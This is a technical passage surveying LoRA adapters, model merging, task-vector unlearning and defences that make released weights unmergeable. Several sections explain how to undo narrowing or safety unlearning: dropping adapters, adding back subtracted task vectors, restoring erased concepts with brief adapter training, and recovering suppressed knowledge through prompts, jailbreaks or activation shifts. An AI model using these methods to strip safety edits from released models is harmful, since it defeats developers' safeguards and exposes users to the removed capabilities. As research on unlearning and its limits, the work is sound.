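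LoRA's small update was enough for the tasks tested in the original paper. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, RoBERTa-base averaged 87.2 with 0.3 million trained parameters, compared with 86.4 for full fine-tuning of all 125 million. The full fine-tuning score came from earlier work. Other researchers have found that LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning on harder tasks such as writing code.

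### Keeping an adapter apart or merging it

While the adapter is a separate file, the software computes each layer's output in two parts and adds them:

h = W_0x + sB(Ax)

Leaving out the second part returns the base exactly, because nothing has altered W_0.

A developer can instead do the addition once and store W_0 + sBA as an ordinary weight matrix. The merged model runs as fast as the base, whereas a separate adapter takes extra time at every layer. In speed tests for *EpiLoRA* (2026) on an H100 data-centre processor, the adapter added 1.9 milliseconds per token in one mode of vLLM, a popular program for running language models. The paper's method reduced this to 0.4 milliseconds, but the model still ran 9–14% slower than it did without an adapter.

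Undoing a merge requires either the adapter or a copy of the base model. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting the adapter's update recovers the base weights W_0, so a server can exchange one merged adapter for another. The recovered weights may differ slightly from the originals if the software rounded the merged weights. Anyone with a copy of the base can load that instead. Someone with only the merged file can do neither, but *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) showed that someone with several LoRA derivatives of an unreleased base can recover its weights almost exactly.

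How a developer releases a narrowed model therefore affects how easily users can undo the narrowing. If the developer publishes the base model and the adapter as separate files, users can restore every lost ability by leaving out the adapter. With a merged file, they at least have to find the base model.

Adapters also depend on the exact version of their base model. Apple built a language model into its operating systems and let app developers train adapters for it, so that many apps could share the same frozen weights. In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer noted that each new version of the system model meant retraining every adapter. The reply was that Apple no longer supports adapters as of version 27 of its operating systems.

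### One base, many adapters

A company with a hundred specialized models can store the base once. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) gives the total size for N adapters as

S_base + N · S_adapter

Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 would take about 354 GB to store, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full fine-tunes.

A server can also run many of these models at once. *MinT* (2026) describes a system that keeps one base model in GPU memory and handles each request as follows.

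1. Look up which adapter the request needs.
2. If that adapter is already on the graphics processor, use it. If it is in the server's ordinary memory, move it across. Otherwise, join a queue to load it from shared storage.
3. Start generating the answer with the adapter attached to the base.

Requests for different adapters can share a batch and a single copy of the base weights, since W_0 is the same for all of them. The server computes the base's part of each layer for the whole batch together, then computes each request's adapter part separately and adds it (*InfiniLoRA*, 2026).

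The separate parts slow down serving when a batch contains many adapters. In tests for *LoRazor* (2026), a system that trims the adapter computation, vLLM completed fewer requests per second as the number of different adapters grew. With requests spread evenly across 128 adapters, LoRazor completed 2.55 times as many requests as vLLM on a Llama model and 3.02 times as many on a Mistral model. On Llama-3.2-3B, LoRazor's throughput levelled off at about 126 requests per second, and the wait for the first word rose sharply when 150 requests arrived each second.

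Companies with several servers also have to decide where to put each adapter. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) assigns adapters to servers based on each adapter's rank and popularity. With 50 to 200 adapters, this method handled up to twice as many requests as S-LoRA, an earlier system, so it needed as few as half the processors for the same work.

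*Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) reports that 77.7% of requests to one image-generation service used no adapter, 20.7% used one and 1.6% used several. A request took 23.6 seconds without an adapter and 39.2 seconds with one. Loading an adapter typically took 4.4 seconds, so most of the extra time came from merging and running it.

### Two adapters at once

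When two adapters are active on the same base, each layer uses

W = W_0 + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂

Each product is a compactly stored task vector, so this is ordinary task arithmetic, and the two can interfere like any other task vectors.

Combining adapters does introduce one new way to go wrong. Software has to add or average the products, not the matrices they come from. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) works out the difference. With equal weights, averaging the factors first gives

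½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The last two terms connect the inputs that one adapter responds to with the outputs that the other produces, a connection neither adapter was trained to make. Averaging factors can also cancel two adapters that have exactly the same effect. Reversing every sign in both factors leaves an adapter's update unchanged, because (−B)(−A) = BA, but averaging the original factors with the reversed ones gives zero.

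Some researchers use such cross-connections deliberately. *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write* (2026) places the A matrices of all the adapters in one stack and the B matrices in another, then joins the stacks with a small trained matrix G:

ΔW = B_stack G A_stack

If G is the identity matrix, this is the plain sum. Other entries in G let inputs recognised by one skill affect the outputs of another, so the choice of entries determines which skills can influence which others.

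Simply summing adapters can do considerable damage. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) merged four adapters into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one after another. The model's score fell from 70.7% to 60.3% on GSM8K and from 62.8% to 44.5% on HumanEval, but only from 15.4% to 14.2% on a set of harder mathematics problems. Task arithmetic with λ = 0.5 and TIES both kept the GSM8K score within the margin of error of the original, but DARE did not. In another test, including a defective adapter among the four raised the GSM8K loss from 10.5 to 21.7 points, so some of what looks like interference may come from a single defective adapter.

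*Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) found that combining adapters can also change how a model answers by bringing back latent traces of step-by-step reasoning, apparently because the adapters conflict in the final layers.

Choosing adapters separately for each input reduces interference. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) selects the twenty most relevant adapters from a library and gives almost no weight to unrelated ones. It found that destructive interference was not a dominant effect under this method. A server could select adapters this way, but a developer who needs a single merged file has to choose one set of coefficients to use for all inputs.

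Adding adapters has limits even when they don't interfere with each other. Suppose one adapter has taught a model whom a singer married, and another has taught it where that woman was born. *Position* (2025), a critique of recycling old adapters, argues on theoretical grounds that a linear combination of the two will not enable the model to say where the singer's wife was born. The model would have to use the first fact to look up the second, but the combination only mixes each adapter's direct response to the prompt.

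### What LoRA forgets

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA usually damages the base model's abilities less than full fine-tuning does, as one might expect given how few parameters it trains, but that the damage has a different form. They compared the two methods on Llama-2-7B, trained on mathematics or code, and on RoBERTa-base, trained on six classification tasks.

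They applied the singular value decomposition, which DG-Hard uses on the weight difference, to the whole weight matrix before and after training. Full fine-tuning slightly altered the strongest patterns of the original matrix. LoRA added strong new ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues call a pattern an "intruder dimension" if its direction *y* is unlike every direction *x_i* in the original matrix:

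cos(y, x_i) < ε for every i

Here ε is a chosen threshold. A direction can pass this test even though the original directions span the whole space. For example, a direction spread evenly over 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 1/64 with each.

Fully fine-tuned models had almost no intruders among the ten strongest patterns in each matrix, while LoRA models had many, at least up to rank 256 in Llama-2. A mathematics adapter of rank 2,048 had none, which suggests that restricting the update to a few patterns helps create intruders.

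LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both had learned the new task equally well. But RoBERTa adapters trained at high learning rates had many intruders and forgot more than the fully fine-tuned model. In that experiment, the number of intruders correlated strongly with the amount of forgetting (rank correlation 0.97) but not with accuracy on the new task.

To test whether intruders cause the forgetting, the researchers changed the strength of the strongest intruder in each matrix:

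W = W_0 + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

An intruder with strength σ and directions *u* and *v* can be weakened by multiplying σ by λ, where λ = 1 leaves it unchanged and λ = 0 removes it. Setting λ = 0.3 in a Llama-2 mathematics model removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. In a RoBERTa model, λ = 0.7 also removed a third of the forgetting, with no loss of accuracy. Weakening an original pattern of similar strength made forgetting worse, so the benefit did not come simply from making the weights smaller.

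This gives the owner of a LoRA derivative a more selective repair than blending. It needs only the weights from before and after training, plus some tests to choose λ. DG-Hard can't repair such a model. A rank-16 update to a 4096 × 4096 matrix has at most 16 nonzero singular values, so the median singular value is zero. That makes DG-Hard's threshold zero, so it keeps the whole update.

The evidence is less clear when a developer trains a model on several tasks in a row. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks, merging the adapter after each one and starting a new one for the next. Each adapter added its own intruders, and the LoRA models lost earlier skills faster than the fully fine-tuned one, especially at the lowest ranks. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning,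 but it tested only one LoRA configuration, and full fine-tuning still finished with a higher average accuracy (64.5% against 59.5%). In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), where the models learned a single new task, higher ranks led to more forgetting. Neither a low rank nor a high one therefore reliably prevents forgetting.

### How far an adapter can be turned up

Anyone with a separate adapter can change its strength by multiplying *s*. Lowering the strength blends the model with its base, while raising it can ruin the model. Xie and Alanwar (2026) found this damage in *The Intruder Threshold* when they measured how well adapted models predicted Wikipedia text. The table gives perplexity, which is lower when the predictions are better.

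| Multiple of the trained strength | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics, rank 256 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 13.7 | 15,562 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions, rank 16 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 7.8 |

Xie and Alanwar derived a formula for the multiple *m* at which the first intruder should appear in a layer:

m = θ / σ₁

The top number, θ, depends only on the singular values of the original matrix, so a developer can calculate it before training. The bottom number, σ₁, is the largest singular value of the adapter's update. An intruder appears once the update's strongest pattern is strong enough to stand out from those already in the matrix. Full fine-tuning spreads its change over so many patterns that none comes close to that strength.

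The formula's prediction was within a factor of two for 82% of layers. Guessing the same typical value for every layer of an adapter did equally well, although that value has to be measured first. The formula was better at identifying which layers had intruders. Given one layer with an intruder and one without, it ranked them correctly 89% of the time.

With rank-256 adapters at their trained strength, intruders appeared in none of OLMo-2's layers, 8–17% of Qwen's and Llama's, and 91% of Mistral's. Doubling the strength of the Mistral adapter raised the model's perplexity from 9.7 to 9,092. Limiting each layer's update according to that layer's threshold reduced forgetting by 62% on the most fragile model, without reducing performance on the new task.

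### HyperRepair

The repairs described so far change the weights for every prompt. *HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the damaged model as it is and attaches a much smaller network that corrects the model's output only when needed. Unlike a low-rank adapter, this side network has its own layers and changes none of the model's weights, so a developer can't merge it into them.

Tang and colleagues trained a generator, HyperNet, to produce a side network for any LoRA derivative of a given base, because training one for every derivative would be slow. Repairing a new derivative takes four steps.

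1. Run 150 general prompts through the base and the derivative. At each layer ℓ, average the difference between their activations *h* at the last token of the prompt:

   δ_ℓ = average of (h_ℓ,derivative − h_ℓ,base)

2. Record the direction and size of δ_ℓ for every layer. Together these form the derivative's "activation fingerprint".
3. Give the fingerprint to HyperNet, which produces all the side network's parameters by adding an adjustment for this derivative to a template that all derivatives share.
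4. Attach the side network. It reads activations from six of the derivative's layers and computes a correction *c* to the last one.

A gate then decides how much of the correction to apply. It computes a number g(x) between 0 and 1 from the prompt *x*, and the final activations become

h_repaired = h + g(x)c

Tang and colleagues trained the gate to be close to 1 for general prompts and close to 0 for prompts in the derivative's specialty. When the gate is 0, the derivative's outputs are the same as before the repair.

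They fine-tuned adapters for twelve tasks on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each base model, they trained side networks directly for nine of the twelve fine-tuned models, used these networks to train HyperNet, and tested it on the other three models. In the main experiment, those three had been fine-tuned to classify contract clauses, classify requests to a voice assistant, and answer questions about a passage that require calculation. The table gives averages over fifteen general benchmarks, calculated from the published scores.

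| Derivative | Base | Unrepaired | HyperRepair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, contract clauses | 63.3 | 52.6 | 61.2 |
| Qwen, assistant requests | 63.3 | 46.2 | 55.5 |
| Qwen, passage questions | 63.3 | 63.1 | 66.7 |
| Llama, contract clauses | 57.1 | 42.1 | 48.7 |
| Llama, assistant requests | 57.1 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| Llama, passage questions | 57.1 | 50.5 | 55.9 |

Overall, HyperRepair raised general performance from 82.5% of the base's score to 93.4%, closing about three-fifths of the gap. The derivatives kept 99.5% of their score on their own tasks. The side network adds about 0.13% to the parameter count, and generating one took less than a minute on a single data-centre processor. The Qwen derivatives averaged 54.0 without repair, 57.0 with forgetting-aware pruning (which edits the weights) and 61.2 with HyperRepair.

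These averages hide large differences between abilities. The repair raised the MATH score of the Qwen model for assistant requests from 0 to 35.8, near the base model's 39.3. But on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the Llama model for contract clauses improved only from 28.1 to 28.4. Its base model scores 64.0, and guessing would give about 25.

Some of the improvement is new learning rather than recovery. Tang and colleagues trained the side networks and HyperNet on labelled examples from the same general subjects as the tests, mostly from the benchmarks' own training sets. This probably explains why the repaired Qwen model for passage questions did better than its base. The small size of the side network suggests that much of the lost ability was still latent in the derivatives, but the labelled examples make it hard to tell how much.

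The fingerprint accounted for only about a third of the gain in the general average. When the researchers gave all three Qwen derivatives the same side network, the average fell by 2.24 points, out of a total gain of about seven. Removing the gate, so that the correction stayed on for every prompt, raised the general average further but lowered scores on the derivatives' own tasks.

All of these derivatives were adapters on a public base, which allows a simpler repair. A server could use a similar gate to switch the adapter off for general prompts and let the base answer them. If the gate recognised every such prompt, the general score would equal the base's without a side network. Tang and colleagues did not include this option in their comparison.

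## Removing an ability by subtraction, and adding it back

A developer can also use weight arithmetic to narrow a model on purpose. To stop an image model from recognising makes of car, the developer first trains a copy to recognise them better, then subtracts the resulting task vector from the original:

θ_narrow = θ − λτ

The subtraction moves the weights away from the original, in the direction opposite to the extra training. It doesn't undo an earlier step, because the original never had that training. To first order, if adding λτ raises the score of the right answer, subtracting it lowers the score by the same amount.

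### The first negation experiments

Ilharco and colleagues called this negation and tested it in 2022 on CLIP, using the eight image tasks from their addition experiments. They subtracted one task's vector at a time and used ImageNet, a general recognition test, to check for side effects. The table gives accuracy for the largest CLIP model, averaged over the eight tasks.

| | Task to forget | ImageNet |
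|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.8 | 75.5 |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0 | 72.9 |
| Random vector of the same size | 60.9 | 72.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9 | 16.3 |

Subtraction lowered accuracy on the chosen task by 45.8 percentage points and ImageNet accuracy by 2.6. Subtracting the random vector lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same amount but hardly affected the chosen task, so the direction of the task vector matters. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the task, removed the ability more thoroughly but severely damaged the model's other abilities.

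The loss on ImageNet is small partly because the experiment requires it. According to *NegMerge* (Kim, Han and Choe, 2025), the method sets λ so that the model keeps at least 95% of its original accuracy on held-out ImageNet data. The experiment measures how far accuracy on the other task falls within that limit. It stays above the level of guessing, which would average about 5% across the eight tasks.

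Ilharco and colleagues also used subtraction to make a language model less toxic. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic online comments, after which 57% of the texts it generated were toxic. They then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model.

| | Toxic texts | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 Large | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
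| Random vector | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | above 10¹⁰ |

Subtraction did better on both measures than fine-tuning the model on polite comments. After gradient ascent, the model produced no toxic text only because it could no longer write. The first column measures how often a model writes toxic text, and this can fall even if the model is still able to write such text.

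### NegMerge

The result of a subtraction depends heavily on how the developer trained the copy. Kim and colleagues found that accuracy on the task to forget varied by up to 15 percentage points with settings such as the learning rate. Developers usually train 10 to 30 copies with different settings and keep the best one. NegMerge uses them all:

τ_merged = (1/n) Σ m ⊙ τ_k

The mask *m* is 1 for a weight if all *n* task vectors changed it in the same direction, and 0 otherwise. Changes of +0.02, +0.05 and +0.02 average to +0.03, while changes of +0.02, +0.05 and −0.01 become zero. TIES would have kept the two positive changes in the second case. The copies all learned from the same data, so Kim and colleagues assume that changes shared by every copy come from the data and that other changes come from the training settings.

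With 30 fine-tuned copies, NegMerge changed fewer than 10% of the weights. On the smallest CLIP model, it lowered average accuracy on the tasks to forget to 20.8%, compared with 23.6% for the best single task vector, with almost the same ImageNet accuracy. Linearized fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the tasks to forget much further, to 8.9% for the best single vector and 8.0% for NegMerge.

To check their assumption, Kim and colleagues subtracted only the changes on which the copies disagreed. Accuracy on car makes fell from 59.6% to 40.2%. Subtracting the changes on which the copies agreed lowered it to 27.4%. The shared changes are the better ones to subtract, but the ability isn't confined to them.

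They also tried adding the merged vector to the smallest CLIP instead of subtracting it.

| | Vector subtracted | Original CLIP | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car makes | 27.4 | 59.6 | 87.1 |
| Textures | 27.2 | 43.9 | 76.3 |
| Scenes | 47.2 | 63.3 | 76.3 |

A task vector that removes an ability when subtracted from a model's weights can also strengthen that ability when added. A developer who removes an ability this way first has to train a model that is unusually good at the unwanted task, and has good reason to keep both that model and its task vector private.

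Subtraction is also a standard baseline in research on language models. *DUSK* (2025), a study of unlearning, includes it along with a two-stage variant. The variant first trains the model to do worse on the data to be forgotten, then retrains it on the same data and subtracts the weight change that the retraining produced.

### UNMERGE

These methods all need a separate copy of the model trained on the material to forget. *UNMERGE* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) instead takes the whole change that the model's own training made to its weights, τ_m, and splits it into a part to remove, τ_F, and a remainder.

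1. **Record.** Run the images to forget and the images to keep through the model. In each layer, find the main directions of the inputs for each group.
2. **Separate.** Choose the τ_F that minimises ‖(τ_m − τ_F)P_F‖² + μ‖τ_F P_R‖² + γ‖τ_F‖². Here P_F keeps only the part of a matrix that acts on the main directions of the forgotten images, and P_R does the same for the kept images.
3. **Subtract.** Multiply τ_F by a scaling coefficient and subtract it from the model.

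The first term is small if the remainder no longer responds to the forgotten images. The second is small if the removed part doesn't respond to the kept ones, and the third limits the size of the edit. At the exact minimum, τ_F takes the following share of the original change along each direction:

1 / (1 + γ + μσ²)

where σ runs from 0, for a direction that only the forgotten images use, to 1, for one that the kept images use fully. With γ = 0.5 and μ = 20, the share is 67% at σ = 0, 15% at σ = 0.5 and 5% at σ = 1. The method therefore leaves shared directions almost untouched, where plain subtraction would damage them.

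Tang and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50, a pretrained image classifier that they had fine-tuned on a hundred classes. They removed five related classes at a time, such as five kinds of tree, and compared the result with a model retrained without those classes. The table shows averages over three such groups.

| | Forgotten classes | Kept classes, training images | Kept classes, new images |
|---|---|---|---|
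| Retrained without them | 0.0 | 100.0 | 80.5 |
| Plain subtraction | 2.3 | 95.1 | 72.8 |
| NegMerge | 3.4 | 95.8 | 73.5 |
| UNMERGE | 0.1 | 99.8 | 79.3 |

UNMERGE came close to matching retraining and took eight seconds. NegMerge had little advantage over plain subtraction here. A preliminary test on a three-billion-parameter Llama model gave results similar to those of RMU, an established unlearning method.

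UNMERGE removes whole concepts better than it removes individual images. When Tang and colleagues used it to make a model forget half of the training images of each kind of tree, accuracy fell to about 72% on both that half and the half meant to be kept. A model retrained without the first half scored 71% on it and 99.9% on the other. The two halves look alike, so no direction in the network separates them.

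### Exact unlearning through merging

Subtraction removes someone's data exactly only if the developer prepared for it before training. Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, propose fine-tuning a separate copy of the base model θ_0 on each person's data and adding up the task vectors:

θ = θ_0 + τ_1 + τ_2 + … + τ_T

If person *u* asks for deletion, the company computes θ − τ_u. This gives exactly the weights it would have had without that person's data, because each copy started from θ_0 and was trained independently. In a model trained on everyone's data together, each gradient step depends on all the earlier ones, so there is no separate τ_u to subtract.

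Instead of storing every task vector, the company can keep the data and repeat the training when a deletion request arrives, provided that the random seed, software and hardware are the same, so that the training gives identical weights. Suppose 500 people ask for deletion one after another. Retraining a joint model after each request means training on about 125,000 people's data in total, counting repeats, while the merging method needs 499 retrainings, each on one person's data. This accounts for the 250-fold reduction in training that Kuo and colleagues report.

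Adding so many task vectors causes severe interference. On a set of questions about 200 fictional authors, the merged model did no better than the base. To correct this, Kuo and colleagues assign each weight a random sign before training and let every copy change it only in that direction. They then record which weights each copy changed and, when answering for person *c*, apply only those parts of the merged change:

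θ_c = θ_0 + m_c ⊙ (τ_1 + τ_2 + … + τ_T)

This raised the average probability of the correct answer from 0.09 to 0.94. The gain was much smaller on a set of mathematics problems, from 18.8% to 22.6%. One person's mask takes 1/32 of the space of a model, so 500 masks take about as much space as 16 models.

Deletion is exact only for the influence of the fine-tuning data. The method can't remove anything the base model learned in pre-training, and it doesn't remove an ability that other people's data also teach. Deletion is also reversible, because anyone who still has τ_u can add it back. The company therefore has to destroy both the vector and the data it could use to recreate τ_u.

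### Reversing a subtraction

The same is true of any subtraction. Someone who knows τ and λ can recover the original model:

θ_narrow + λτ = (θ − λτ) + λτ = θ

This doesn't rely on the first-order expansion, because it restores the weights themselves and not just similar behaviour. The only error comes from rounding.

Someone who has both the original and the narrowed model can calculate the removed change without knowing either τ or λ, since θ − θ_narrow = λτ. They already have the original, so restoring it would be pointless, but they can apply the difference to a further derivative. If an insurer fine-tunes the narrowed model and changes its weights by δ, then

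(θ_narrow + δ) + λτ = θ + δ

which is the original model plus the insurance training. Nothing in this calculation requires the developer to have used subtraction. For any unlearning method that keeps the architecture, the original weights minus the unlearned weights form a task vector that reverses the change. Whether δ still works well on top of θ is uncertain, as it is for any transplanted change.

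If the original is secret, an outsider has to estimate τ, perhaps from a similar model fine-tuned on the same task. Write τ̂ for the estimate and λ̂ for its scaling coefficient. The repaired model then differs from the original by

e = λ̂τ̂ − λτ

Let *c* be the cosine similarity between τ̂ and τ, and suppose it is positive. The error is shortest when λ̂ = λc‖τ‖ / ‖τ̂‖, which gives

‖e‖ = λ‖τ‖ √(1 − c²)

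| Cosine between estimate and true vector | Share of the removed change still missing, by length |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 44% |
| 0.69 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% |

In the UNMERGE experiments, Tang and colleagues retrained their classifier from the same pretrained weights on the same data, changing only the order of the images. The task vectors had a cosine of about 0.69. This suggests that even an outsider who repeated the developer's training could expect an error more than two-thirds as long as the original subtraction. When the classifiers started from random weights, the cosine was about 0.005, so an estimate made that way would correct almost nothing.

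A large error e in the weights can produce only a small error in behaviour. To first order, the remaining change in an output is ∇f(x; θ) · e. This is zero if the estimate raises the output by as much as the subtraction lowered it, even if the estimate and the true task vector differ in every other direction. The random-vector experiment gives some reason to expect the leftover error to do little harm, since a random step as long as the whole task vector lowered CLIP's scores by only a few points. But errors in an estimated task vector aren't random, and these experiments don't test how much of an ability an estimate restores.

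A developer can also reverse a subtraction by accident. If two task vectors point in partly opposite directions, subtracting the second adds back some of the first. *CATA* (2026), a method for handling a series of unlearning requests, identifies such conflicts as one reason forgotten knowledge can return after a later request. It stores earlier unlearning vectors and accounts for them when combining new ones.

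### Tests on models unlearned by other methods

Most unlearning methods train the model instead of subtracting a vector. There seems to be no published test of how much of a removed ability returns when someone merges a model trained this way with its original or with an ordinary derivative.

The closest merging experiment combined two models trained to forget. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry in a competition to make a seven-billion-parameter language model forget certain documents and personal details. The team trained two adapters with the same method but different settings, so that one forgot too much and the other too little, and merged them with TIES.

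One measure of forgetting was a membership test, which uses the probability a model assigns to texts to distinguish forgotten texts from ones it has never seen. A score of 0.5 means that the two groups are indistinguishable by this test. A higher score suggests that some memory remains, and a score near zero means that the model assigns the forgotten texts an abnormally low probability. The two models scored 0.022 and 0.818, and the merged model scored 0.501.

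By this measure, merging moved the more forgetful model back towards the one that remembered more. But a combined score for forgetting the right material and keeping the rest fell only slightly, from 0.968 for the more forgetful model to 0.939 after merging. On the organisers' hidden data, the merged model did almost as badly on the membership test as the more forgetful model had locally. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that merging restores forgotten material, and it doesn't show what merging with the original model would do.

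*Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* (2025) blended an unlearned image classifier with its original. No blend performed better at unlearning than the unlearned model. However, the aim was to find a better way to forget, so the result doesn't show how quickly the forgotten material returns as more of the original is blended in.

Researchers have tested adapters more directly, mainly on image generators. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) started with Stable Diffusion models from which six methods had erased Van Gogh's style. It trained a new adapter for each model on images in that style, keeping the model's own weights fixed. The table gives an erasure score, which falls as a detector finds the style more often.

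| Erasure method | Score before | Score after adapter training |
|---|---|---|
| CeFlune (the paper's own method) | 99% | 0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 92% | 72.5% |
| ESD, SPM, UCE and ConceptPrune | – | 1.5–18.5% |

Brief training restored the style in five of the six models. The paper suggests this could be useful to a developer whose reasons for erasing a concept have changed. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) also restored erased concepts, using an adapter and only a few images, but was less successful where the erasure had replaced the concept more deeply.

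These adapters learned from examples of the missing concept, so they may have taught it to the model again instead of uncovering what remained. Fitting the same adapter to a model never trained on Van Gogh's paintings would help distinguish these explanations. The same training had much less effect on the AdvUnlearn model, which shows that the erasure method matters.

Some developers put the erasure in an adapter. *UnGuide* (2025) trains one adapter to remove an object, such as dogs, and another to remove an artist's style, then adds a weighted sum of the two to the base model. As with other adapters, users who get these as separate files can leave them out.

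### Low scores and missing knowledge

A model can perform poorly on a task while retaining most of what it needs to do it. To make the model answer wrongly, subtraction only has to lower the right answer's score below a wrong one's, and earlier layers may still contain the information that distinguished them.

Tang and colleagues checked for this by training a simple linear classifier on the features of their unlearned models. The classifier could still recognise the forgotten classes after UNMERGE and every other approximate method they tried. They also found that merely blocking the forgotten labels in the unedited model's output matched retraining on their main performance score and on a membership test. Low accuracy on the forgotten classes is therefore not enough to show that a model has lost the knowledge, because the answer may only be blocked.

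A model can also score low on material it was meant to forget because it is broken in general. The merged model by Xu and colleagues answered a question about someone's email address with a string of sixes, and gave the same answer when asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in. It scored 0.35 on fifty common-knowledge questions, compared with 0.88 for the original model, so its good forgetting score came partly from general damage.

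Tests on language models give conflicting results on how much unlearned knowledge can be recovered without further training. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) tried rephrased questions, jailbreaks, worked examples and lower-precision weights on one unlearned model with six billion parameters, and none of them restored the knowledge. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) recovered some knowledge by changing only the prompt. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) recovered knowledge by shifting the model's activations. Random shifts of the same kind worked much less well, which suggests that unlearning had suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it.

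*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* uses prompts to recover unlearned knowledge because changing the weights produces a new model, and finding the knowledge there doesn't prove that the unlearned model still had it. The same objection applies to any repair that adds a donor's task vector, since the knowledge may have come from the donor. This matters less to someone who relies on the ability being absent, because a person with the weights can make the new model whether or not the unlearned model kept the knowledge.

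## Making a released model resist merging

Weight arithmetic works only if the two models' weights are compatible. A developer can't recall published weights, but can try to publish them in a form that works alone but breaks when someone merges it with another model.

Wei, Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Disrupting Model Merging*, present their method, PaRaMS, as the first defence of this kind. They are concerned that when a company publishes a fine-tuned model to show what it can do, a competitor will ignore the licence and steal the model's skill by merging it into its own product. Watermarks can reveal this theft afterwards but don't prevent it. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape*, add that users can recombine published weights into mixtures that get around safety training.

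Jang and colleagues define the goal, which they call unmergeability, by two conditions. Write ΔW* for the protected weight change and ΔW′ for an ordinary one that does the same task about equally well alone. Then

- the base plus ΔW* has a low loss;
- a merge that includes ΔW* has a much higher loss than the same merge with ΔW′ in its place.

The second condition compares two merges because merging often costs some accuracy anyway. A defence deserves credit only for the additional loss.

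### PaRaMS and MergeLock: the same function with different weights

Merging relies on derived models keeping their base's order of units. PaRaMS changes that order in the ordinary layers. Because of permutation symmetry, this doesn't affect the output, so PaRaMS can choose the order that moves the weights farthest from the base's.

It treats the attention layers differently. To decide how much attention one word should pay to another, a Transformer computes a query from the first word and a key from the second, then multiplies them to get a score. PaRaMS multiplies each component of the query by a random number and divides the matching component of the key by the same number. A single component shows the effect:

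| | Query weight | Key weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Protected model | 20 | 0.3 | 6 |
| Average of the two | 11 | 1.65 | 18.15 |

The original and protected models behave identically, but averaging their weights triples the score. Merging the protected model with another derivative of the original does similar damage, because that derivative's weights are still close to the original's.

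MergeLock, which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Model Unmerging*, uses a more general version of this trick. If x and y stand for the two words, as rows of numbers, the score before the usual rescaling is

xW_Q (yW_K)ᵀ = x W_Q W_Kᵀ yᵀ

MergeLock picks a random invertible matrix A, replaces W_Q with W_Q A, and replaces W_K with W_K(A⁻¹)ᵀ. The score becomes

x W_Q A A⁻¹ W_Kᵀ yᵀ = x W_Q W_Kᵀ yᵀ

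so nothing changes. But averaging the protected weights with the original ones gives

½(W_Q A + W_Q) · ½(A⁻¹W_Kᵀ + W_Kᵀ) = ¼ W_Q (2I + A + A⁻¹) W_Kᵀ

This matches the original only if the bracket acts like 4I, which almost never happens with a random A. The unwanted terms arise in the same way as when two adapters are merged by averaging their factors instead of their products. MergeLock inserts a second pair of matrices, B and B⁻¹, between the value and output weights, which determine what information attention passes on.

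Each A is the product of a random matrix, a reordering and a scaling, and every attention head gets its own. PaRaMS uses only scaling in these layers. Wang and colleagues found that the query and key weights of one image model were 0.3 from the base's after ordinary fine-tuning, 20.1 with PaRaMS and 270.3 with MergeLock. They leave the ordinary layers alone because a nonlinear step separates the two weight matrices there, and the second matrix can undo a reordering after that step but not a general matrix.

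Anyone who has the matrices can convert the model back, so a developer can give them to licensed users as a key.

The query and key part of MergeLock doesn't carry over directly to many language models. Llama and Qwen models, for example, rotate each query and key according to the word's position before multiplying them. This puts the rotation between A and A⁻¹, which then cancel only if A commutes with the rotation. Wang and colleagues tested MergeLock on CLIP and the text model Flan-T5, which don't use these rotations, and left large language models to future work.

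### Accuracy after merging, and after attempts at repair

Both methods leave the protected model's own accuracy unchanged, apart from rounding. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on seven image tasks and merged the models in pairs, with one model in each pair protected by PaRaMS. Without protection, a merge of the models for car makes and textures scored 70.6% and 77.1% on the two tasks. With the car model protected, the merged model scored 0.6% and 2.1%, about what guessing would give. It lost the texture model's skill as well as the car model's, though the original texture model is unchanged.

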